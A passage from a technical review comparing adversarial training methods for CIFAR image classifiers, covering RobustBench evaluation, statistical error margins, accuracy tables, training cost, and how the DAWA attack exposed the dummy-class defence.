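Apart from a constant factor, this is LBGAT's loss without its penalty on a shift common to all the logits. In the later paper, Cui and colleagues move the KL weights towards this equal weighting by raising them to a power, where a power of zero would make them all equal. Lowering the power from 0.4 to 0.2 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.76% to 66.69% and reduced robustness from 31.91% to 31.23%. More equal weights favoured clean accuracy, which fits LBGAT's large gain on this dataset, but the CIFAR-100 ablation does not include a power of zero.

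This explanation does not apply to SCORE, whose squared error is even less sensitive to unlikely classes than the KL divergence. In the earlier LBGAT example where the two networks differed only on the truck logit, the KL divergence was about 0.02, but the squared difference between the probabilities was only 0.00005. The improved KL loss is instead more sensitive to unlikely classes than the KL divergence, yet both papers report gains over the KL divergence. The decoupled KL experiments do not include SCORE's loss, so they cannot show whether the two gains have a common cause, such as less influence from badly misclassified images.

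## How the reported gains compare under the same tests

Most of the papers above compare a new method with TRADES or plain adversarial training, and rarely with the other new methods. Each also trains its baselines differently. RobustBench's maintainers run the same attack on networks from different papers, which removes one source of disagreement. The networks can still differ in architecture, training data or training recipe, so a fair comparison has to hold those fixed too.

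### What RobustBench controls

Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the image are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same image, and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. LBGAT, HAT, UIAT and the other methods that change only the training satisfy the rules because they produce an ordinary network.

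Each entry needs a public paper and normally the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They mark entries without weights as unverified and may later remove those entries.

AutoAttack also issues a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues repeated Square Attack with 30 random starts, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

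The rules do not limit the size of the network, the length of training or the data. Extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, and the maintainers mark entries that use it. Even with these marks, a network's rank reflects its size, data and whole training procedure, not just its loss.

Croce and colleagues maintain a list of downloadable CIFAR-10 networks, which in May 2026 had 75 defended networks and one trained normally. It includes TRADES, LBGAT, HAT, SCORE and the decoupled KL loss. UIAT, squeeze training, ARREST, AR-AT and RPAT are missing, so their scores come only from papers.

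### How large a difference has to be

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a different 10,000 would give slightly different scores. If a network's accuracy is $a$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{10{,}000}}$$

This is 0.5 points at 50% accuracy and 0.36 points at 85%, so the 95% margins are about ±1.0 and ±0.7 points.

Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. If exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the images, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/10{,}000}$. Papers seldom publish $d$, but it can be estimated from results in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Four ResNet-18s were attacked with ten-step PGD, and on more than 80% of test images either all four networks were right or all four were wrong.

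On the remaining images, at most four of the six pairs of networks can disagree, which happens when the networks split two against two. The average pair therefore disagrees on at most two thirds of 20%, or 13.3%, of the images. That gives a 95% margin of about ±0.7 points for a difference in robust accuracy between similar networks.

Variation between training runs adds to this error, though it was small in the squeeze training experiments. Averaging more runs does not remove the error from the test set, because every run is tested on the same images. The attack itself adds almost no variation. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation stayed below 0.02 points.

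### WideResNet-34-10 without extra data

These scores come from the RobustBench list, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Decoupled KL | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| DAJAT | 88.71% | 57.81% |

LBGAT's clean accuracy is 3.30 points higher than that of TRADES, far more than sampling error can explain. Its effect on robustness is close to zero, since its robust accuracy was 0.22 points above that of TRADES (52.64%) in the LBGAT paper but is 0.22 points below it in this list.

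The clean accuracy of TRADES is identical in both places, so the network is probably the same. The randomness in AutoAttack is far too small to explain a difference of 0.44 points, but rounding the perturbation limit might explain it. A limit of 0.031 is 7.9/255, which is slightly easier to withstand than 8/255. For the TRADES ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues tested, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 62.09% at 4/255 to 47.62% at 8/255, or 3.6 points for each 1/255. At that rate, the rounding would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points. It could also explain why Suzuki and colleagues list the released LBGAT network at 52.18%, not 52.86%.

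The decoupled KL loss has 4.01 points higher robust accuracy than TRADES, but its recipe includes adversarial weight perturbation, which already leads TRADES by 3.09 points. The remaining 0.92 points are slightly more than the estimated sampling error.

DAJAT, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), beats LBGAT by 0.49 points of clean accuracy and 4.95 points of robust accuracy. It trains on both lightly and heavily altered versions of each image and gives the two kinds separate batch normalisation layers. Waseda and colleagues proposed that a similar separation, between clean and attacked images, helps explain LBGAT's success. The scores don't separate the effect of DAJAT's normalisation layers from that of its varied images, but they show that a network can reach LBGAT's clean accuracy at much higher robustness without extra data.

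### ResNet-18 without extra data

More of the methods have published results for a ResNet-18. The next table compares each method with the TRADES network from the same set of experiments, which removes some of the differences in training recipe. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, both on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Result | TRADES in the same experiments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
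| AR-AT | 87.82% / 49.02% | 81.25% / 48.54% | +6.57 / +0.48 |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 79.67% / 47.62% | +4.02 / +0.32 |
| LBGAT | 85.00% / 48.85% | 81.25% / 48.54% | +3.75 / +0.31 |
| UIAT | 85.01% / 49.11% | 82.45% / 48.88% | +2.56 / +0.23 |
| SCORE (squared error, clipped) | 83.75% / 49.57% | 81.47% / 49.14% | +2.28 / +0.43 |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% / 50.50% | 82.41% / 49.37% | +0.69 / +1.13 |
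| HAT | 83.05% / 49.60% | 82.41% / 49.63% | +0.64 / −0.03 |
| TRADES + RPAT | 80.02% / 47.47% | 79.67% / 47.62% | +0.35 / −0.15 |

The LBGAT figures come from Waseda and colleagues, and the HAT figures from Yang and colleagues. The other figures come from the papers that proposed the methods.

Squeeze training is the only method here that improves robustness by more than 0.7 points. The others mostly recover clean accuracy while keeping robustness about the same, and AR-AT recovers the most.

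The TRADES baselines differ from each other by up to 2.78 points of clean accuracy and 2.01 points of robust accuracy, which is as large as many of the reported gains. RAAT's lead of 4.02 points is measured against the weakest baseline. RAAT would have 1.28 points higher clean accuracy and 1.69 points lower robust accuracy than the TRADES network that Yang and colleagues trained.

AR-AT, LBGAT and UIAT all have higher clean accuracy than that same baseline, but their robust accuracy is 0.5 to 0.8 points lower. Yang and colleagues averaged the weights of their TRADES network during training, which may explain some of this difference. AR-AT with weight averaging has 86.44% clean and 50.28% robust accuracy, both higher than the TRADES network's.

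The HAT paper reports 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy, which are 1.85 points higher and 0.52 points lower, respectively, than in the rerun by Yang and colleagues. UIAT's published scores are higher than the HAT paper's by 0.11 points for clean accuracy and 0.03 points for robust accuracy, or 11 and 3 images out of 10,000. These results are not enough to tell which of the two methods is better.

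### Generated images change more than the loss does

The largest improvements in the RobustBench list come from training on images made by a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic pictures. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-28-10s, and the last column compares each with the first row.

| Network | Clean / robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and others, 1 million images | 87.33% / 60.73% | |
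| HAT | 88.16% / 60.97% | +0.83 / +0.24 |
| SCORE | 88.61% / 61.04% | +1.28 / +0.31 |
| Older generator, 100 million images | 87.50% / 63.38% | +0.17 / +2.65 |
| Better generator, 1 million images | 91.12% / 63.35% | +3.79 / +2.62 |
| Better generator, 20 million images | 92.44% / 67.31% | +5.11 / +6.58 |
| Better generator, 20 million images, decoupled KL | 92.16% / 67.73% | +4.83 / +7.00 |

The fifth row comes from the comparison by Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Croce and colleagues. The networks with the better generator are from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

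HAT and SCORE improve robustness by amounts well within the sampling error. SCORE's gain of 1.28 points in clean accuracy exceeds the sampling error no matter how many mistakes the two networks share. They misclassify 12.67% and 11.39% of clean images, so they can disagree on at most 24% of them, which gives a margin of error of just under ±1 point. HAT's gain of 0.83 points in clean accuracy exceeds the sampling error only if the networks being compared share a fair number of their mistakes, which is likely.

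Using 100 times as many images from the older generator raised robustness but barely changed clean accuracy. Even a million images from the better generator raised both. The recipes differ in other ways, such as longer training, so the generator may not account for all of the gain. Still, the better generator added about three times as much clean accuracy as SCORE did over the same baseline.

The normally trained WideResNet-28-10 in the list has 94.78% clean accuracy, 7.45 points more than the baseline. HAT closes 11% of this gap, SCORE closes 17%, and the 20 million better images close 69%. These shares are somewhat too high, because a normally trained network would also improve with the extra images.

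Pang and colleagues' SCORE paper reports the same baseline at 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy matches RobustBench, but the clean accuracy is 1.36 points lower, and the cause is unclear. The RobustBench figure is safer because the maintainers test networks themselves. Using it reduces SCORE's apparent gain in clean accuracy from 2.6 points to 1.3.

Dong and colleagues also trained large networks on generated images and report that UIAT outperforms earlier methods in this setting. The result is not on the RobustBench leaderboard, so it lacks that benchmark's independent check.

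HAT's advantage over the baseline is much greater on the smaller PreActResNet-18, where HAT has 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, and the baseline has 83.53% and 56.66%. But a PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images beats HAT on both, with 87.35% and 58.50%.

For a weaker attacker, the loss of clean accuracy can disappear. RobustBench has a second CIFAR-10 ranking that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5. The usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows much larger changes, since changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives a length of 1.74. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the best network in the second ranking had 82.32% robust accuracy and 95.74% clean accuracy, almost one percentage point more clean accuracy than the normally trained network.

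### Using a clean and a robust network together

LBGAT discards the clean network after training, but another approach keeps both networks and combines their outputs for every image. Its best-known entries on RobustBench pair a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16. Adaptive smoothing has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a version that needs no further training, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

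A weighted average shows why combining a robust network with a clean one can work. Suppose there are two classes, and the robust network has 60% of the weight. On a clean image, the robust network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.4, but the clean network gives it 0.99. The average is 0.64, so the combination is right even though the robust network alone is wrong. Now suppose an attack reduces the clean network's probability for the correct class to zero. If the robust network still gives it 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the prediction is still correct. If the robust network gives it 0.7, the average is 0.42, and the combination is wrong even though the robust network alone would have been right.

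The list also includes a single robust WideResNet-70-16 with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. If this is typical of the robust networks in these pairs, mixing raises clean accuracy by about two points and lowers robust accuracy by one to three points. Mixing also requires running two large networks on every image. No single-network training method on the list reaches 95% clean accuracy at this perturbation limit.

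Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, argue that one fixed set of weights can hardly handle both clean and attacked images, because the average weights of the filters are distributed differently in normal and robust networks. They propose a network that adjusts its filter weights for each image, using a small extra network, the router, to estimate whether the image is clean or attacked.

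Their derivation shows that adversarial training adds a penalty on the loss gradient, which pushes the weights in a different direction. That explains why the two kinds of network end up with different weights, but not why a single set could not classify both clean and adversarial inputs well. AR-AT is a partial counterexample, because it shares every weight except those in the normalisation layers, and switching those layers gave it 92.84% clean accuracy.

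### Training cost

The papers report training times from different machines and networks, so the figures below are rough. Each figure is the time for one epoch as a multiple of the time for one epoch of plain adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

| Method | Relative time per epoch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | 1.15 | Measured |
| RPAT | 1.2 | Count of passes through the network |
| UIAT | 1.3 | Measured against TRADES |
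| TRADES | 1.5 | Measured |
| LBGAT | 1.5 | Measured |
| HAT | 1.65 | Estimated from TRADES |

HAT also needs a clean network trained in advance. ARREST does too, but it then fine-tunes that network for only 20 adversarial epochs. A normal epoch takes one forward and backward pass per image and an adversarial epoch takes eleven, so 100 normal epochs and 20 adversarial ones take 320 passes per image. Plain adversarial training for 100 epochs takes 1,100. ARREST therefore needs about a third as much computation as plain adversarial training, including its feature comparisons.

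Using generated images takes much more compute if the generator must be trained first. Wang and colleagues estimate that plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card, whereas training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 can take 30 hours on an A100. Training on the generated images also takes longer, at least 400 epochs in the recipe with the better generator. Researchers can download generated images for CIFAR-10, but for a new dataset they would have to train a generator.

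### Single scores for accuracy and robustness

Some papers combine clean accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$ into one number, usually the mean $M$ or the harmonic mean $H$:

$$M = \frac{a+r}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally, which favours fragile networks. The normally trained network on the RobustBench list has a mean of 47.4, even though its robust accuracy is zero.

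The harmonic mean gives that network a score of zero, because it depends more on the lower of the two figures. A small gain in robustness raises $H$ by $(a/r)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy. This factor is 2.9 at 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and 4.4 for TRADES on CIFAR-100, at 56.50% and 26.87%. The harmonic mean therefore weights robustness differently from one dataset to another, even when the user's needs are the same.

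The choice of score can decide which method wins. Wang and colleagues list 18 methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data. These are five of them:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAJAT | 85.71% | 52.48% | 69.1 | 65.1 |
| RiFT | 83.44% | 53.65% | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| Vanilla feature distillation | 88.30% | 46.60% | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| HAT | 84.90% | 49.08% | 67.0 | 62.2 |
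| MMA Training | 85.50% | 37.20% | 61.4 | 51.8 |

Of the 18, DAJAT has the highest mean, and RiFT, which fine-tunes the part of a robust network that matters least for robustness, has the highest harmonic mean. The order of HAT and vanilla feature distillation also depends on which mean is used. Ordinary tuning can also move the two means in opposite directions. In the original TRADES experiments, lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 3 raised the mean from 66.2 to 66.7 but slightly lowered the harmonic mean.

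Wang and colleagues ran none of the 18 methods themselves. They copied 13 rows from the original papers, three from another paper and two from RobustBench. The table is therefore a useful collection of reported results, but not a controlled comparison. The ReBAT row gives 78.71% clean and 51.49% robust accuracy on a slightly different architecture, PreActResNet-18. The RPAT paper lists ReBAT at 82.09% and 50.72% on that same architecture.

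The row for vanilla feature distillation includes an AutoAttack result, which the 2022 version of that paper lacked. The best network in that version had 54.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. If the new row describes a similar network, its accuracy is about eight points lower under AutoAttack, which supports the suspicion that PGD was too weak a test.

Averages also don't show differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy usually had more even robustness across the ten classes. MART was an exception, as its robustness varied noticeably more between classes than that of similarly robust methods. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, HAT lowered accuracy on the worst class, which neither combined score would show.

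### Dummy classes

Wang and colleagues compiled the table to compare the 18 methods with their own, DUCAT, which appeared to beat them all. They noticed that different robust networks fail on largely the same attacked images, and concluded that requiring an image and its attacked copy to have the same label is too strict. DUCAT adds a "dummy" class for each real class, to which the network can assign attacked images. A CIFAR-10 network then has 20 outputs instead of ten. If it predicts "dummy dog", a rule outside the network changes the answer to "dog".

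Training uses labels that divide the probability between a class and its dummy version. A clean photograph of a dog gets 0.75 for "dog" and 0.25 for "dummy dog". In the default settings, its attacked copy gets 1 for "dummy dog". The loss averages the cross-entropies on the two images. On CIFAR-10, this training begins only at epoch 105 of 130, after ordinary adversarial training. The method increased the time per epoch by 12.9% on average.

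On a ResNet-18, adding dummy classes to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. No other method in these comparisons gained nearly as much on both measures without extra data.

Some results gave reason to doubt the dummy-class network's robustness. When Wang and colleagues gave clean images only the original label and attacked images only the dummy one, the network did very well under ten-step PGD but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. Starting the method five epochs earlier made accuracy under the two attacks differ by up to 20 points. With a perturbation limit of 32/255, plain adversarial training kept 0.39% accuracy and the dummy-class network kept 6.74%. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the defence generalises to larger attacks, but it could equally mean that the attack was optimising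 the wrong objective.

### How an attack on the dummy classes succeeded

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that it was. Suppose an attacked image of a dog has these logits:

| Dog | Dummy dog | Cat | Dummy cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary attack tries to make any class score higher than "dog". It succeeds here because "dummy dog" scores higher, but the recovery rule changes the answer back to "dog", so the final prediction is correct. To cause a real mistake, the attack must raise one of the cat logits above both dog logits.

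DAWA therefore raises the cross-entropy for the true class and for its dummy at the same time. With $z_y$ for the true class's logit and $z_{y+K}$ for its dummy's, the attack maximises

$$w \, L(z, y) + (1-w)\, L(z, y+K), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight $w$ directs the attack at whichever of the two logits is higher. In the example, with $c = 2$, $w$ is 0.02, so the attack works almost entirely on lowering the "dummy dog" logit. If the "dog" logit becomes the higher one, the attack switches to lowering that instead. Before computing the cross-entropy, DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, which reduces rounding errors in the gradient.

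The table shows the accuracy of the dummy-class ResNet-18s under AutoAttack and under DAWA with 1,000 steps, all at 8/255. The first column of results is for the same training methods without dummy classes.

| Dataset and training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
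| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In every row, dummy classes appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but they leave the network less robust than before when the attack takes them into account. Against plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than the whole of AutoAttack did. (The paper's table gives 29.52%, but a figure caption gives 26.42%, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Using the table's figure, the mean score with dummy classes drops from 73.7 to 59.2, below the 64.8 for plain adversarial training without them.

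Wang and colleagues considered whether an attacker might exploit the pairing of classes. They assumed the attacker knows the network's weights but not the recovery rule, which runs outside the network, and suggested that a defender could shuffle the dummy classes to hide the pairs. They conceded that an attacker could infer the pairs from repeated queries. This should be easy with the weights and a few labelled images, since the network would usually assign attacked images of dogs, for example, to the same dummy class.

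An attacker could also build the recovery rule into the network. If each class's score is the higher of its two logits, the network becomes an ordinary ten-class classifier with the same predictions, and AutoAttack can run on it directly. Yu and colleagues write that attacking this combined output is not enough, but they do not report a separate result for it. Some of the 29-point drop may therefore come from attacking the combined output rather than from DAWA's weighting.

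The dummy-class network has usable gradients, gives the same output every time and runs no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's restrictions alone would not have excluded it. An evaluation would have measured its robustness correctly if it had treated the recovery rule as part of the classifier.

### Which methods have faced attacks designed against them

Once researchers examined how adversarial logit pairing and dummy classes worked, both proved much less robust than they had seemed. TRADES and the network of Mądry and colleagues have survived far more scrutiny, because researchers routinely test new attacks on them. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the best attack on the Mądry network was only 0.03 points more effective than the second best, which suggests that further attacks would have gained little.

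LBGAT, HAT, SCORE and the decoupled KL loss have public networks on the RobustBench list, so anyone can attack them. Where their RobustBench scores can be compared with those in their own papers, the two are within 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence of robustness than a determined attack that failed, because researchers may not have tried one. Methods without an entry on the list, such as UIAT and AR-AT, have had even less outside testing.

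The risk is lower for all of these than it was for dummy classes, because they leave a network whose highest logit is its final answer, and AutoAttack is designed to change which logit is highest. But logit pairing also left an ordinary network, so methods that match clean and adversarial outputs still need testing with the kind of long attack that exposed its weakness. For a mixture of networks, or a network with a router, the attack also has to target the combined output, including the part that sets each component's weight.
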